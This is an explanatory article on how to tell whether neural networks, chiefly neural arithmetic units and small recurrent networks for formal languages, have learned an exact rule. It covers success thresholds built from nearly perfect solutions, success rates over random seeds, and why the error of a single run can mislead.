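# Measuring whether a neural network has learned the exact logic of a task: success criteria, success rates over random seeds, and the limits of single-run error

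## The task, the networks and what counts as an exact solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the network example inputs, compares its outputs with the correct ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, often repeating this millions of times. For most uses, such as recognising faces or translating text, nobody can write down the correct rule, and people judge a network by how close its outputs come to the correct ones. Addition and multiplication have exact rules, so a network trained on them either computes the rule or approximates it over some range of numbers.

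These two outcomes are hard to tell apart. One worked-out method comes from research on arithmetic units, which are network layers designed to add, subtract, multiply or divide exactly when their weights take particular values. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) started this line of work in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*. Madsen and Johansen (2019) then proposed a way to test whether such units had learned the intended operation, in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*.

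### Having the rule and fitting the examples

Take the smallest case, a network with two inputs, two weights and one output:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If both weights are 1, the output is x₁ + x₂ for any two inputs. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2022) uses this example to explain what it means for weights to express a rule. Writing out the network's calculation gives an expression that holds for all valid inputs, so no test data are needed.

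Now suppose training stops at weights of 1.01 and 0.99. The error is 0.01 × (x₁ − x₂), so the network is never off by more than 0.01 when both inputs lie between 1 and 2. For inputs of 1,000 and 2, however, it returns 1,011.98 instead of 1,002. Anyone who tested it only on inputs between 1 and 2 would mistake it for an adder.

Larger networks usually make larger errors than this because they pass their intermediate results through a fixed curved or kinked function (an activation function), which helps them fit complicated patterns. Trask and colleagues showed the effect on a very simple task, returning the input number unchanged. For each of several activation functions, they trained 100 small networks on numbers from −5 to 5 and tested them on the integers from −1,000 to 1,000. A network that always answered 0 would have an average error of 500. The average error was 494 for networks with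 the S-shaped tanh function, 84 for networks with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and less than 0.0001 for networks with no activation function.

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so the ReLU network can solve the task perfectly with the right weights, but training did not find them.

An exact solution is a set of network weights that computes the task's rule correctly for every valid input, apart from rounding errors, which arise because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. Valid inputs exclude cases like division by zero and inputs that a given unit cannot handle by design, as in an example below.

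### Error, ranges, seeds and runs

The usual measure of a network's error on numerical tasks is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the network's outputs y and the correct outputs t over N examples:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (yᵢ − tᵢ)²

Two outputs that miss their targets by 0.1 and 0.3 give an MSE of (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05. An exact solution has an MSE of zero, apart from rounding error, on any set of valid inputs.

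The average depends heavily on which inputs go into it, as the adder with weights of 1.01 and 0.99 shows. The training range, which the papers call the interpolation range, is the interval that supplies the training inputs and the validation inputs, a separate set for checking progress. The test inputs come from the extrapolation range, an interval outside the training range. There is no particular reason to expect a network that has only fitted the examples to be right there.

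Training starts from random weights and, in these experiments, uses examples drawn at random during training. A computer generates these random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A run is one complete training of one network from one seed. The public code for these experiments, *stable-nalu* by Madsen and Johansen, takes the seed and the maximum number of training steps as settings in the command that starts a run. According to its documentation, fixed seeds reproduce the published results exactly. A different seed gives the same architecture different starting weights and examples, and may well lead to a different result.

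### The simple function task

Trask and colleagues devised the "simple function" task but published few details of how they generated the data. Madsen and Johansen supplied a full procedure with adjustable settings. With the default settings, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 100 numbers at random, evenly spread over the interval from 1 to 2.
2. Take a slice of consecutive numbers a quarter as long as the list, so 25 numbers, and add them up. Call the sum a.
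3. Take a second slice of 25 numbers that overlaps the first by half its length, and add these up too. Call the sum b.
4. Apply one operation to the sums: a + b, a − b, a × b or a ÷ b. The result is the target t.
5. Train the network to produce t from the 100 numbers.
6. For the test, draw the 100 numbers from the interval from 2 to 6 and change nothing else.

The slices' positions are random but stay the same in training and testing. For example, the first slice might run from the 11th number to the 35th and the second from the 24th to the 48th. They would share 12 numbers, and 62 of the 100 inputs would not affect the answer.

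(The paper gives the defaults as a subset ratio of 0.25 and an overlap ratio of 0.5. Its pseudocode subtracts the overlap ratio directly from positions in the list, which at these values would start the second slice before the list begins. The ratio makes sense only as a share of the slice.)

The network receives the 100 numbers and the target, but no information about which numbers count or which operation combines the sums. Mistry and colleagues split the difficulty into three parts: selecting the relevant inputs, performing the operation, and getting the training signal through two layers at once. We cannot tell from a failure on the task alone which part went wrong.

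The choice of ranges makes the test severe. Each sum of 25 numbers lies between 25 and 50 in training and between 50 and 150 in the test, so practically every test sum is larger than any in training. For multiplication, the typical target rises from about 1,400 to about 10,000.

Each run lasts 5 million steps and uses 128 new examples from the training range at every step, or 640 million in total, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain a failure. Madsen and Johansen check each network against a fixed validation set of 10,000 examples from the training range and a fixed test set of 10,000 from the extrapolation range.

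Other groups have run different versions of the task under similar names, so their scores should not go in the same table as scores from the default task. Mistry and colleagues compared the set-ups and found that Schlör and colleagues, who tested an improved NALU in 2020, used two sums with no numbers in common, picked those numbers from scattered positions, and used runs of 100,000 steps. Heim and colleagues, also in 2020, used slices half as long as the list, replaced a ÷ b with 1 ÷ a, and used runs of 50,000 steps.

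### The arithmetic units

An ordinary network layer can multiply its inputs by any weights, but only a few choices of weights carry out exact arithmetic. Arithmetic units restrict the weights to a narrower range of choices. The formulas below are for a single output with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on; a layer with several outputs has a separate set of weights for each.

**The adding NAC.** Trask and colleagues called their first unit the neural accumulator (NAC). Later papers write NAC₊ for it, to keep it apart from its multiplying sibling. It computes a weighted sum,

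z = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = tanh(pᵢ) · σ(qᵢ)

where training adjusts pᵢ and qᵢ. The tanh function runs from −1 to 1 and the sigmoid function σ from 0 to 1, so each weight stays between −1 and 1. Both curves flatten out towards their ends, and Trask and colleagues expected this to draw the weights towards −1, 0 and 1. A weight of 1 adds the input, −1 subtracts it, and 0 leaves it out. Inputs of 4, 7 and 2 with weights of 1, 0 and −1 give 4 − 2 = 2.

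**The multiplying NAC.** This unit, which the papers write NAC•, does the same thing to logarithms, since adding logarithms multiplies the numbers behind them:

z = exp( Σ wᵢ · log(|xᵢ| + δ) )

The small constant δ keeps the logarithm away from zero. (The papers use the letter epsilon for it, but epsilon also has another job in this field, as the tiny shift that turns an exact solution into a nearly perfect one.) Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, rewrote the formula in a form that is easier to read:

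z = ∏ (|xᵢ| + δ)^wᵢ

Each input is raised to the power of its weight. A weight of 1 multiplies by the input, −1 divides by it, 0.5 multiplies by its square root, and 0 turns it into a factor of 1.

The absolute value in the formula discards the sign, so the unit computes −3 times 2 as 6 and can be correct only when the inputs are positive or their signs cancel. The unit is also unstable when inputs are near zero. With δ = 0.1, ten inputs close to zero and weights of −0.5, it outputs about 100,000. Madsen and Johansen argue that this instability, which comes from allowing division, also makes multiplication harder to learn.

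**The NALU.** The neural arithmetic logic unit of Trask and colleagues contains both NACs and a gate g that chooses between them. With s for the output of the adding NAC and m for that of the multiplying NAC,

y = g · s + (1 − g) · m, with g = σ( Σ Gᵢxᵢ )

where the Gᵢ are further weights. The two NACs share one set of weights wᵢ. At g = 1 the unit adds and subtracts; at g = 0 it multiplies and divides. In between it does neither. Inputs of 3 and 4 with weights of 1 have a sum of 7 and a product of 12, and a gate at 0.5 returns 9.5.

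The gate's value also depends on the inputs. Mistry and colleagues cite an example from Schlör and colleagues in which the network must add first (2, 2) and then (−2, −2). Reversing the signs of the inputs changes the gate value from g to 1 − g, so a gate that selects addition for the first pair selects multiplication for the second, and no setting of the gate weights is right for both.

**The NAU.** Madsen and Johansen introduced the neural addition unit (NAU) as a simpler replacement for the adding NAC. They had two complaints about the older unit. With the usual starting values, which are as often positive as negative, the average training signal reaching qᵢ is zero. And in their experiments the weights did not reliably settle at −1, 0 or 1. The NAU drops tanh and the sigmoid and uses the weights directly:

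z = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with each wᵢ cut back to the interval from −1 to 1 after every step

A penalty added to the training error pushes the weights towards the wanted values. It is the average, over all weights w in the layer, of the smaller of |w| and 1 − |w|, so a weight of 0.5 adds the most and weights of −1, 0 and 1 add nothing. The penalty starts at zero and grows later, because an early penalty could trap a weight on the wrong side of 0.5. In the multiplication experiments, it stays at zero for the first million steps and reaches full strength after two million.

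**The NMU.** The neural multiplication unit (NMU), from the same paper, avoids logarithms altogether:

z = ∏ (wᵢxᵢ + 1 − wᵢ), with each wᵢ between 0 and 1

At a weight of 1 the factor is the input itself. At a weight of 0 it is 1, which changes nothing. Take inputs of 3, 5 and 2 with weights of 1, 0 and 1. The three factors are

- 1 × 3 + 1 − 1 = 3
- 0 × 5 + 1 − 0 = 1
- 1 × 2 + 1 − 1 = 2

and their product is 6, which is 3 × 2 with the 5 left out. Replace the first input by −3 and the unit returns −6, where the multiplying NAC would still give 6. Now let the weights be slightly off, at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The factors become 2.8, 1.4 and 1.9, and the product is about 7.45. Small errors in several weights add up quickly here, and larger inputs make it worse.

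The NMU cannot divide. Madsen and Johansen left division out deliberately, given the trouble near zero.

| Unit | Weight of −1 | Weight of 0 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding NAC | subtracts the input | leaves it out | adds it |
| Multiplying NAC | divides by the input | leaves it out | multiplies by it |
| NALU, gate at 1 | subtracts the input | leaves it out | adds it |
| NALU, gate at 0 | divides by the input | leaves it out | multiplies by it |
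| NAU | subtracts the input | leaves it out | adds it |
| NMU | outside the permitted range | leaves it out | multiplies by it |

### What an exact solution looks like

The simple function task needs two layers, one to form the sums and one to combine them. For multiplication, Madsen and Johansen pair an adding NAC with a multiplying NAC, or an NAU with an NMU. Each NALU network has two NALUs in a row, and ordinary linear layers serve as a comparison.

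A miniature version from the same paper has four inputs and the rule (x₁ + x₂) × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄). The first layer has two outputs. Weights of 1, 1, 0, 0 produce the first sum, and weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 produce the second. The second layer multiplies the two sums, with weights of 1 and 1. For inputs of 1, 1.2, 1.8 and 2, the sums are 2.2 and 6, and the network returns 13.2. All ten weights have to be right. In the full task, the first layer has 200 weights, of which 50 should be 1 and 150 should be 0.

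The exact solution is not unique. Swapping the two rows of first-layer weights gives another exact solution. In the NAU and NMU network, changing all 50 ones to −1 negates both sums and leaves their product unchanged. Addition has even more solutions, because a plain linear network can halve every first-layer weight, double every second-layer weight, and compute the same function. Comparing a network's weights with a single reference solution would wrongly reject some networks that have learned the rule.

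In another experiment, Madsen and Johansen attached an NMU to a network that read handwritten digits. They found that training could settle on combinations like 0.1 × 81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9, where the reading network outputs 81 and the NMU, with a weight of 0.1, turns it into the correct 9. They describe this as solving the problem in an unintended way, and they added a penalty to prevent it. Whether such a network counts as having "the logic" depends on what one wants from it. The output is right, but the NMU has not simply selected its input, and its weight no longer has the meaning given in the table.

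Madsen and Johansen argue that logic is discrete, so a solution to the simple function task is either correct or wrong. They want an evaluation to answer three questions.

1. Has the network learned the underlying logic?
2. How often does it learn the correct solution?
3. How fast does it get there?

The first question needs a yes or no answer for each run, which requires a threshold for the error in the extrapolation range. The second question is about an architecture, and answering it takes many runs with different seeds. In their scheme, speed is the number of training steps before a run first meets the threshold, so it is defined only for successful runs.

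## Why the error of one training run does not show that the rule was learned

Madsen and Johansen proposed their test because researchers were comparing arithmetic units by the MSE of single trained networks. They objected that nobody knew how small an MSE had to be to indicate a correct solution, and that the result depended on the random starting weights. A more basic problem is that a network can have a tiny error and still compute the wrong rule, as the adder with weights of 1.01 and 0.99 did.

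### A wrong rule that fits the training range

Take the task of multiplying two numbers, x₁ × x₂, with both inputs spread evenly between 1.1 and 1.2. How well can a linear rule do, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant? Both inputs have a midpoint of 1.15, and the product splits into two parts:

x₁x₂ = (1.15x₁ + 1.15x₂ − 1.3225) + (x₁ − 1.15)(x₂ − 1.15)

The first bracket is a linear rule, and the remaining product is its error (the residual). The two deviations from 1.15 are independent and average zero, so the residual is uncorrelated with either input and no other linear rule has a lower MSE.

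The MSE is the average of the squared residual. Since the inputs are independent, it equals the average of (x₁ − 1.15)² times the average of (x₂ − 1.15)². For numbers spread evenly over an interval of width w, the average squared distance from the midpoint is w²/12. With w = 0.1,

MSE = (w²/12)² = w⁴/144 ≈ 0.0000007

For inputs between 1.1 and 1.2, the rule is never off by more than 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Fresh validation data from this range would not show that the rule is wrong either, because this bound holds for every input in the range.

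Now test the same rule on inputs from 1.2 to 6. Their midpoint is 3.6 and the interval is 4.8 wide, so the average squared distance from 1.15 is

4.8²/12 + (3.6 − 1.15)² = 1.92 + 6.0025 ≈ 7.92

and the MSE is 7.92², or about 63. Asked for 6 × 6, the rule returns 12.48.

The same calculation for training on 1 to 2 and testing on 2 to 6 has a midpoint of 1.5 and gives these results:

| Training range | Test range | Best linear rule | MSE in training range | MSE in test range |
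|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 6 | 1.15x₁ + 1.15x₂ − 1.3225 | 0.0000007 | 63 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 6 | 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 2.25 | 0.007 | 57.5 |

The rule in the first row has the smaller training error by a factor of 10,000 and the larger test error.

Madsen and Johansen used both pairs of ranges in their 2020 experiments on the full multiplication task, and they report that no model learned it from inputs between 1.1 and 1.2. The linear fit suggests a reason, since a curved surface is almost flat over such a small area. This is probably not the whole reason, because they also trained on inputs from 0.1 to 0.2, an equally narrow range, and do not report the same failure there.

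Trained networks show the same pattern as the worked example. Trask and colleagues trained networks to add up selected inputs and square the sum. A network with sigmoid activation had an MSE of 0.0672 on new inputs within the training range and 2,142 outside it. An untrained network had an MSE of 152 within the range and 4,674 outside it. Training therefore removed nearly all of the error within the range but just over half of the error outside it.

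### An MSE has no scale of its own

A test outside the training range reveals the linear rule immediately, but only because an MSE of 63 is clearly bad for products between 1.44 and 36. An MSE of 0.01 or 0.0001 would be much harder to interpret.

Suppose the two inputs are the side lengths of a rectangle, each between 1.1 and 1.2 metres, and the output is the area. The linear rule has an MSE of 0.0000007. Measuring the same rectangles in centimetres makes every area 10,000 times larger as a number and every squared error 100 million times larger, which raises the MSE to 69. Only the units of the rule's errors have changed, but its MSE is now higher than the 63 it had on the test it failed.

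Rounding error also varies, growing with the size of the numbers. Neural networks commonly use single-precision numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Near 10,000, the typical answer in the multiplication test, rounding the final result can shift it by up to about 0.0005, which makes a squared error of about 0.0000002. Rounding in the earlier sums adds to that. So a network that multiplies correctly can have about the same MSE on large numbers as an incorrect one has on small numbers.

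Published results contain a similar coincidence. *Neural Power Units* (Heim, Pevný and Šmídl, 2020) introduced a unit that can multiply and divide numbers of either sign, and compared it with older units on its own version of the simple function task. Over 10 runs, the NMU's median extrapolation MSE on multiplication was 1.7, the lowest of the five units tested. Its median error on division, which it cannot perform, was slightly lower, at 1.622. The new unit's median error on division was about 0.0000001.

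To interpret an MSE, we need a reference error for the same operation and test inputs. Madsen and Johansen chose the error of a nearly exact solution, while Trask and colleagues had earlier chosen that of an untrained network.

### Scores relative to an untrained network

The score that Trask and colleagues reported is

score = 100 × (MSE of the trained network) / (MSE of a network with random weights)

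Lower scores are better, and a score of 100 means the network does no better than one with random weights. The division removes the units, so it would no longer matter whether the last example used metres or centimetres. It also makes results comparable across operations whose raw errors differ by factors of thousands.

The trouble is that the untrained network's error changes with the test range too. These are the NALU's results for division:

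| | Within the training range | Outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| MSE of the trained NALU | 0.0625 | 0.2920 |
| MSE of the untrained network | 1.175 | 41.56 |
| Score | 5.3 | 0.7 |

When dividing, the NALU's error was almost five times as large on unfamiliar numbers as on familiar ones. Its scores still improved, because they divide its error by that of an untrained network, which grew about 35-fold. Trask and colleagues counted this as a success, and made an exception only for a version of division in which the inputs arrive over time.

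Madsen and Johansen pointed out the artefact and added that a correct solution to division should have a small error in both ranges. None of the units they tested learned division.

It is easy to see how the baseline can grow so much faster than the difficulty of the task. In the default simple function task, a and b are both sums of 25 numbers, so a ÷ b stays close to 1 in either range. A network that answered 1 every time would have an MSE of roughly 0.0015 inside the training range and 0.0035 outside it, without having learned any division. An untrained network's output, however, tends to grow with its inputs and so moves further from the target. (Trask and colleagues may have generated their data differently.)

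Mistry and colleagues, citing Schlör and colleagues, criticise the score more generally because it does not show how far a network is from the exact solution, and because random weights are such a weak baseline that other networks look better than they are. Rounding makes this worse. The sigmoid network that learned to square within its training range has an MSE of 0.0672 there, but its score rounds to 0.0, which Trask and colleagues describe as perfect accuracy. Outside that range, its score is 45.8.

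The denominator also comes from only one randomly initialised network per task. Different random weights would change every score for that task, but not the order of the trained networks.

### One run, the mean and the median

The error of one run describes only one trained network, whichever reference point we use. In the 2019 experiments, an adding NAC paired with a multiplying NAC learned multiplication in 31 of 100 runs that differed only in their seeds. Someone who had trained this pair once would most likely have called it a failure, but could also have called it a success.

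Even if we train several times, the usual summaries of the errors can hide whether the runs learned the rule. Here are two invented architectures with ten runs each. Suppose that rounding gives an exact solution an MSE of 0.00001 on this test.

| | Exact runs | Failed runs | Mean MSE | Median MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 6 | 4, each with an MSE of 60 | 24 | 0.00001 |
| Architecture B | 9 | 1, with an MSE of 2,400 | 240 | 0.00001 |

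B finds the rule far more reliably than A, but its mean MSE is ten times worse because one very bad run accounts for almost all of it. If that run had ended with an MSE of 24, B's mean would have been 2.4, ten times better than A's, with the same number of exact runs. The mean mostly measures how large the errors were in the failed runs, which hardly matters when the aim is an exact solution.

A and B have the same median error. With ten runs, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest errors, so up to four runs can fail without affecting it. With 100 runs, up to 49 can. A measure of spread can also miss the failures. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the runs from their median, is zero for both A and B.

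The result of comparing one run of each architecture would depend heavily on chance. There is a 54% chance that both runs are exact and the architectures look equal, and a 36% chance that only B's run is exact. In the remaining 10% of cases, A looks better, either because only its run is exact or because both runs fail and A's error is smaller.

Heim and colleagues reported the median and the median absolute deviation of 10 runs. They had good reason to avoid the mean, since the NALU's median error on multiplication was about 3 × 10^83. The NMU's entry for the same operation is 1.7 ± 1.4. They add in the text that the best NMUs beat the new units and that some NMUs did not converge, neither of which the entry shows. As Mistry and colleagues note, the median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean, but it discards the information about individual runs that would show how robust a unit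 is to its starting weights.

For a smaller task, Heim and colleagues also plotted the errors of the best of 20 runs for each unit, with medians in an appendix. A best run is fair evidence of what a unit can learn but poor evidence of how reliably it learns, since an architecture that succeeds in one run out of ten has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of succeeding at least once in 20 runs.

### When the exact solution does not minimise the training objective

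The objective is the quantity that training is meant to minimise. In the arithmetic tasks, no solution can have a lower MSE than the exact one, rounding aside. But the objective often also includes a penalty on the weights, known as regularisation, which is meant to stop the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty to the sum of their squares.

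Such a penalty can move the minimum away from the exact solution. Take a network with one weight, output = wx, that should return its input unchanged, and train it on inputs from 1 to 2. The average of x² over that range is 7/3. With an L2 penalty of 0.01w², the objective is

(7/3)(w − 1)² + 0.01w²

and its minimum lies at w = (7/3) / (7/3 + 0.01) ≈ 0.9957. Perfect training would therefore produce a network that returns 995.7 for an input of 1,000. The penalty in the NAU and NMU avoids this, because it is zero at exactly the weights that an exact solution needs. The L1 penalty that Heim and colleagues applied in their larger task is not zero at a weight of 1, though they kept its strength at or below 0.0001.

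Limited data can have a similar effect when the targets are probabilities. The evidence comes from research on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as aⁿbⁿ (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's). A network reads a string one symbol at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. It is usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next.

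In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a small network for aⁿbⁿ by hand. They used an LSTM, which carries a memory from one symbol to the next, and set its weights so that it counts the a's and b's correctly for any n. They then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying settings such as the seed, the amount of data, the starting weights and the regularisation.

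The network with the lowest validation loss was trained on strings with n up to 21 and validated on strings with every n from 22 to 71. It was correct up to n = 72 but failed at n = 73, just beyond the validation range, where it began to accept strings with one b too few. On the full test, with n up to 1,500, its accuracy on the predictable symbols was 77.3%.

Its training loss did not show this. Lan and colleagues calculated the loss at many points around each network and recorded the lowest value. This was 0.358 for both the exact network and the best trained one. It was 0.357 for another network, trained without early stopping (halting a run once the validation loss no longer improves), but the best accuracy they found near that network was only 65%.

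A worse network can have a lower training loss than the exact network if it fits chance variation in the training sample. In the data, a string stops growing with probability 0.3 at each step. Suppose that 290 of 1,000 training strings are empty, where 300 would be expected. A network that puts the probability of an empty string at 0.29 then has a slightly lower training loss than the exact network, which puts it at 0.3.

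L1 and L2 penalties made the problem worse because they grow with the size of the weights, and the exact LSTM uses weights such as 127 and 254 to hold its internal gates almost fully open or shut. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the lowest objective value near the exact network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the best trained network.

Lan and colleagues extended a 2023 result by El-Naggar and colleagues, who had shown for a simpler recurrent network with a ReLU layer that the weights for exact counting do not minimize cross-entropy or MSE. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) gives conditions on the weights of a linear recurrent network that hold if and only if the network counts exactly. Trained networks came closer to meeting these conditions as the training sequences got longer, but never fully did.

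Lan and colleagues recommended minimum description length (MDL) instead, which minimizes the length in bits of a description of the network plus the length of the data when encoded with the network's help. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) had already used MDL to find small networks for several formal languages and for addition, and proved some of them correct for every input. MDL penalizes a weight by the number of bits needed to write it as a fraction, not by its size. The weight 0.1 is 1/10 and takes few bits; 0.02234 is smaller but takes more, because it is 1,117/50,000. The exact LSTM scored about 3,900 and the best trained network about 5,900, so MDL, unlike the earlier objectives, correctly ranked the exact network as better. The comparison covers only the networks and neighbourhoods that Lan and colleagues examined, and another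 network with a lower score and worse accuracy could exist elsewhere.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, studied this question using six languages, including nested brackets and a tiny fragment of English. For three of them, they started ordinary training from an exact or almost exact network, and training moved the networks away from these solutions. Without any penalty, the training loss fell slightly and the test loss rose slightly. For aⁿbⁿ, the test loss rose from 0.1% to 0.2% above the best possible value. With L1 and L2 penalties, the networks drifted further, with a loss up to 5% above the best possible value for nested brackets, although the penalties in this experiment were strong.

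They also tried an evolutionary search, which changes networks at random and keeps the better ones. Without a penalty added to the objective, the search on the English fragment ended with a training loss 4% below the theoretical optimum and a test loss 39% above it. With MDL, the test loss was 2% above the optimum.

These results support the claim about cross-entropy more strongly than the claim that MDL fixes the problem. For the English fragment and one of the bracket languages, the search with MDL replaced the exact network with a smaller one whose test loss was about 2% higher. The settings also list only one seed per experiment, so we do not know how much the outcomes would vary from run to run.

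The larger obstacle is that ordinary training cannot use the MDL objective, because training needs a smooth slope to follow and the objective jumps as the weights change. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that description-length objectives with strong theoretical guarantees exist for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but finds that they are likely to be difficult to optimise.

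Abudy and colleagues made one change that carries over to arithmetic. They judged each network by how far its test loss was from the optimum rather than by the loss itself. They could calculate the optimum because they knew the rule. A network whose loss is clearly above the optimum is flawed, even if the loss is low.

### What the error of one run is good for

A single large MSE is enough to show that a particular network has not learned the rule. For example, a network with an MSE of 63 on products between 1.44 and 36 has not learned to multiply. The difficulties above arise when the error is small, or when someone draws a conclusion about the architecture.

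A single run also takes only a hundredth of the compute of a study with 100 seeds, and its error can roughly rank networks. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) found that networks with a lower validation loss tended to count correctly for longer before their first mistake. That is enough to discard poor settings early in a project. However, this relationship did not provide a way to reach exact counting, because the loss of the LSTMs fell ever more slowly during training and the loss of the ReLU networks showed no clear trend.

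Many tasks have no exact rule to find, or do not need one. A device that only receives inputs between 1.1 and 1.2 could use the linear rule for multiplication and never be off by more than 0.0025. In another experiment, Heim and colleagues fitted networks to a simulated epidemic in which the infection rate depended on two quantities, each raised to the power 0.5. Their best transparent model had a very low MSE, but its powers were 0.57 and 0.62, so it failed by the standard of exactness. With records of a real epidemic, nobody would know the true powers and the case counts would contain errors, so it would be natural to measure how close the predictions were.

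## How a success threshold is set from a nearly perfect solution

Madsen and Johansen judge whether an MSE is small enough by comparing it with the MSE of a network whose weights are almost exactly right.

### The construction

The procedure has four steps.

1. Write down the weights of an exact solution.
2. Shift every first-layer weight by a tiny amount, ε = 0.00001, and leave the second layer exact. The result is the nearly perfect solution.
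3. Draw a million sets of inputs from the extrapolation range and compute the MSE of the nearly perfect solution on them. This MSE is the success threshold.
4. Compute the trained network's MSE on its own test set from the same range. The run meets the success criterion if this MSE is below the threshold.

Take the miniature task again, (x₁ + x₂) × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄). The nearly perfect solution has these weights:

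- first sum: 1 − ε, 1 − ε, ε, ε
- second sum: 1 − ε, 1 − ε, 1 − ε, 1 − ε
- second layer: 1, 1

For inputs of 1, 1.2, 1.8 and 2, the shifted weights give sums of 2.200016 and 5.99994, whose product is 13.199964 instead of 13.2. The error is 0.000036, and the threshold is the average of the squares of such errors.

The signs in this example come from Madsen and Johansen's 2020 paper, which lowers every weight of 1 and raises every weight of 0. Their 2019 paper gives the shift only as plus or minus ε, without specifying which weights go up. The choice of signs matters a good deal in the task with 100 inputs.

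The success threshold is set from a nearly perfect solution rather than an exact one. An exact solution has an MSE of zero on paper, and no run can have an MSE below zero. Mistry and colleagues say they use a nearly perfect reference because rounding leaves even an exact solution with a small error, which comes from the hardware and not from the network's design.

### Thresholds for two inputs

Mistry and colleagues adapted the method to a simpler benchmark, in which a single unit applies one operation to two inputs. They define the output of the nearly perfect solution as follows:

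- addition: (x₁ + x₂) − ε(|x₁| + |x₂|)
- subtraction: (x₁ − x₂) − ε(|x₁| + |x₂|)
- multiplication: x₁x₂(1 − ε)²
- division: x₁(1 − ε) / (x₂(1 + ε))

They simulate the thresholds, but with two inputs we can also calculate them by hand. The average of x² between 2 and 6 is the midpoint squared plus a twelfth of the squared width, or 16 + 16/12 ≈ 17.33.

For addition, the error is ε(x₁ + x₂). The average of (x₁ + x₂)² is 2 × 17.33 + 2 × 4 × 4 ≈ 66.67, so

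threshold = ε² × 66.67 ≈ 0.0000000067

For multiplication, (1 − ε)² is almost exactly 1 − 2ε, so the error is 2εx₁x₂ and

threshold = 4ε² × 17.33² ≈ 0.00000012

Division also has a relative error of 2ε. The average of 1/x² between 2 and 6 is 1/(2 × 6), which makes the threshold 4ε² × 17.33/12, or about 0.0000000006.

The same formulas give the thresholds for all the positive test ranges in the benchmark. They are in billionths here, to save zeros:

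| Test range | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 to 6 | 5.6 | 89 | 0.83 |
| 2 to 6 | 6.7 | 120 | 0.58 |
| 20 to 40 | 370 | 350,000 | 0.47 |

The threshold for multiplication is 0.00035 in the last row, about 400,000 times the threshold in the first row, although the weights are equally close to the exact solution in every row.

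The wrong rules discussed so far fail these thresholds by a wide margin. The adder with weights of 1.01 and 0.99 has an MSE of about 0.00027 on inputs from 2 to 6, which is 40,000 times the threshold. For multiplication, even a linear rule fitted to the test range would have an MSE of at least 1.8, or 15 million times the threshold.

### Thresholds for the task with 100 inputs

In the default simple function task, a and b are sums of 25 inputs each. Let T be the sum of all 100. With the signs from 2020, lowering 25 weights from 1 to 1 − ε takes εa off the first sum, and raising the other 75 from 0 to ε adds ε(T − a). The two sums become

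a + ε(T − 2a) and b + ε(T − 2b)

Test inputs average 4, so T is about 400, and a and b are about 100 each. Each sum is therefore too large by about 200ε, or 0.002. The effect of this error on the result depends on the operation.

**Addition.** The two errors add up to about 0.004. Squared, this is 0.000016.

**Multiplication.** The error is ε[(T − 2a)b + (T − 2b)a], which is about 40,000ε, or 0.4. Squared, this is 0.16.

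For subtraction, the T terms cancel and leave an error of 2ε(b − a). If the slices share 12 inputs, each has 13 that the other lacks, and the average of (b − a)² is 26 × 16/12, or about 35. The threshold is 4ε² × 35 ≈ 0.000000014.

The threshold of 0.16 is much larger than the 0.00000012 for two inputs mainly because the products are now around 10,000. An error of 0.4 is only 0.004% of the answer, compared with 0.002% in the two-input task.

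Other signs would give very different thresholds. Here are the results of the same calculation for three choices:

| Operation | Ones down, zeros up | Random signs (average) | All weights up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.000016 | 0.00000035 | 0.000064 |
| Subtraction | 0.000000014 | 0.00000035 | 0 |
| Multiplication | 0.16 | 0.0035 | 0.64 |

(All these figures come from the hand calculation, not from the published simulations.)

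Subtraction is the most sensitive. If every weight goes up by ε, both sums are too large by εT, so their difference is exactly right and no run can pass. The threshold also depends on which exact solution we shift. We can write a − b as a + (−b), with weights of −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. If we move each −1 to −1 + ε and shift the other weights as before, the errors add instead of cancelling. The threshold becomes 0.000036, about 2,600 times higher, for the same task and ε. Mistry and colleagues' formula for two inputs avoids this problem because its absolute values prevent the errors from cancelling.

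In the 2020 experiments, networks of two linear layers passed in all 100 runs for addition but in only 7 of 100 for subtraction. Madsen and Johansen found this difference interesting but did not explain it. If they used the signs in the first column, the threshold for subtraction was over a thousand times lower than for addition, so some of the difference may come from the threshold rather than the networks.

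### Other ways to set a pass mark

A simpler option is to use the same cut-off for every task. According to Mistry and colleagues, Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020) also used a threshold on the MSE in *iNALU*, and Madsen and Johansen made the threshold depend on the set-up.

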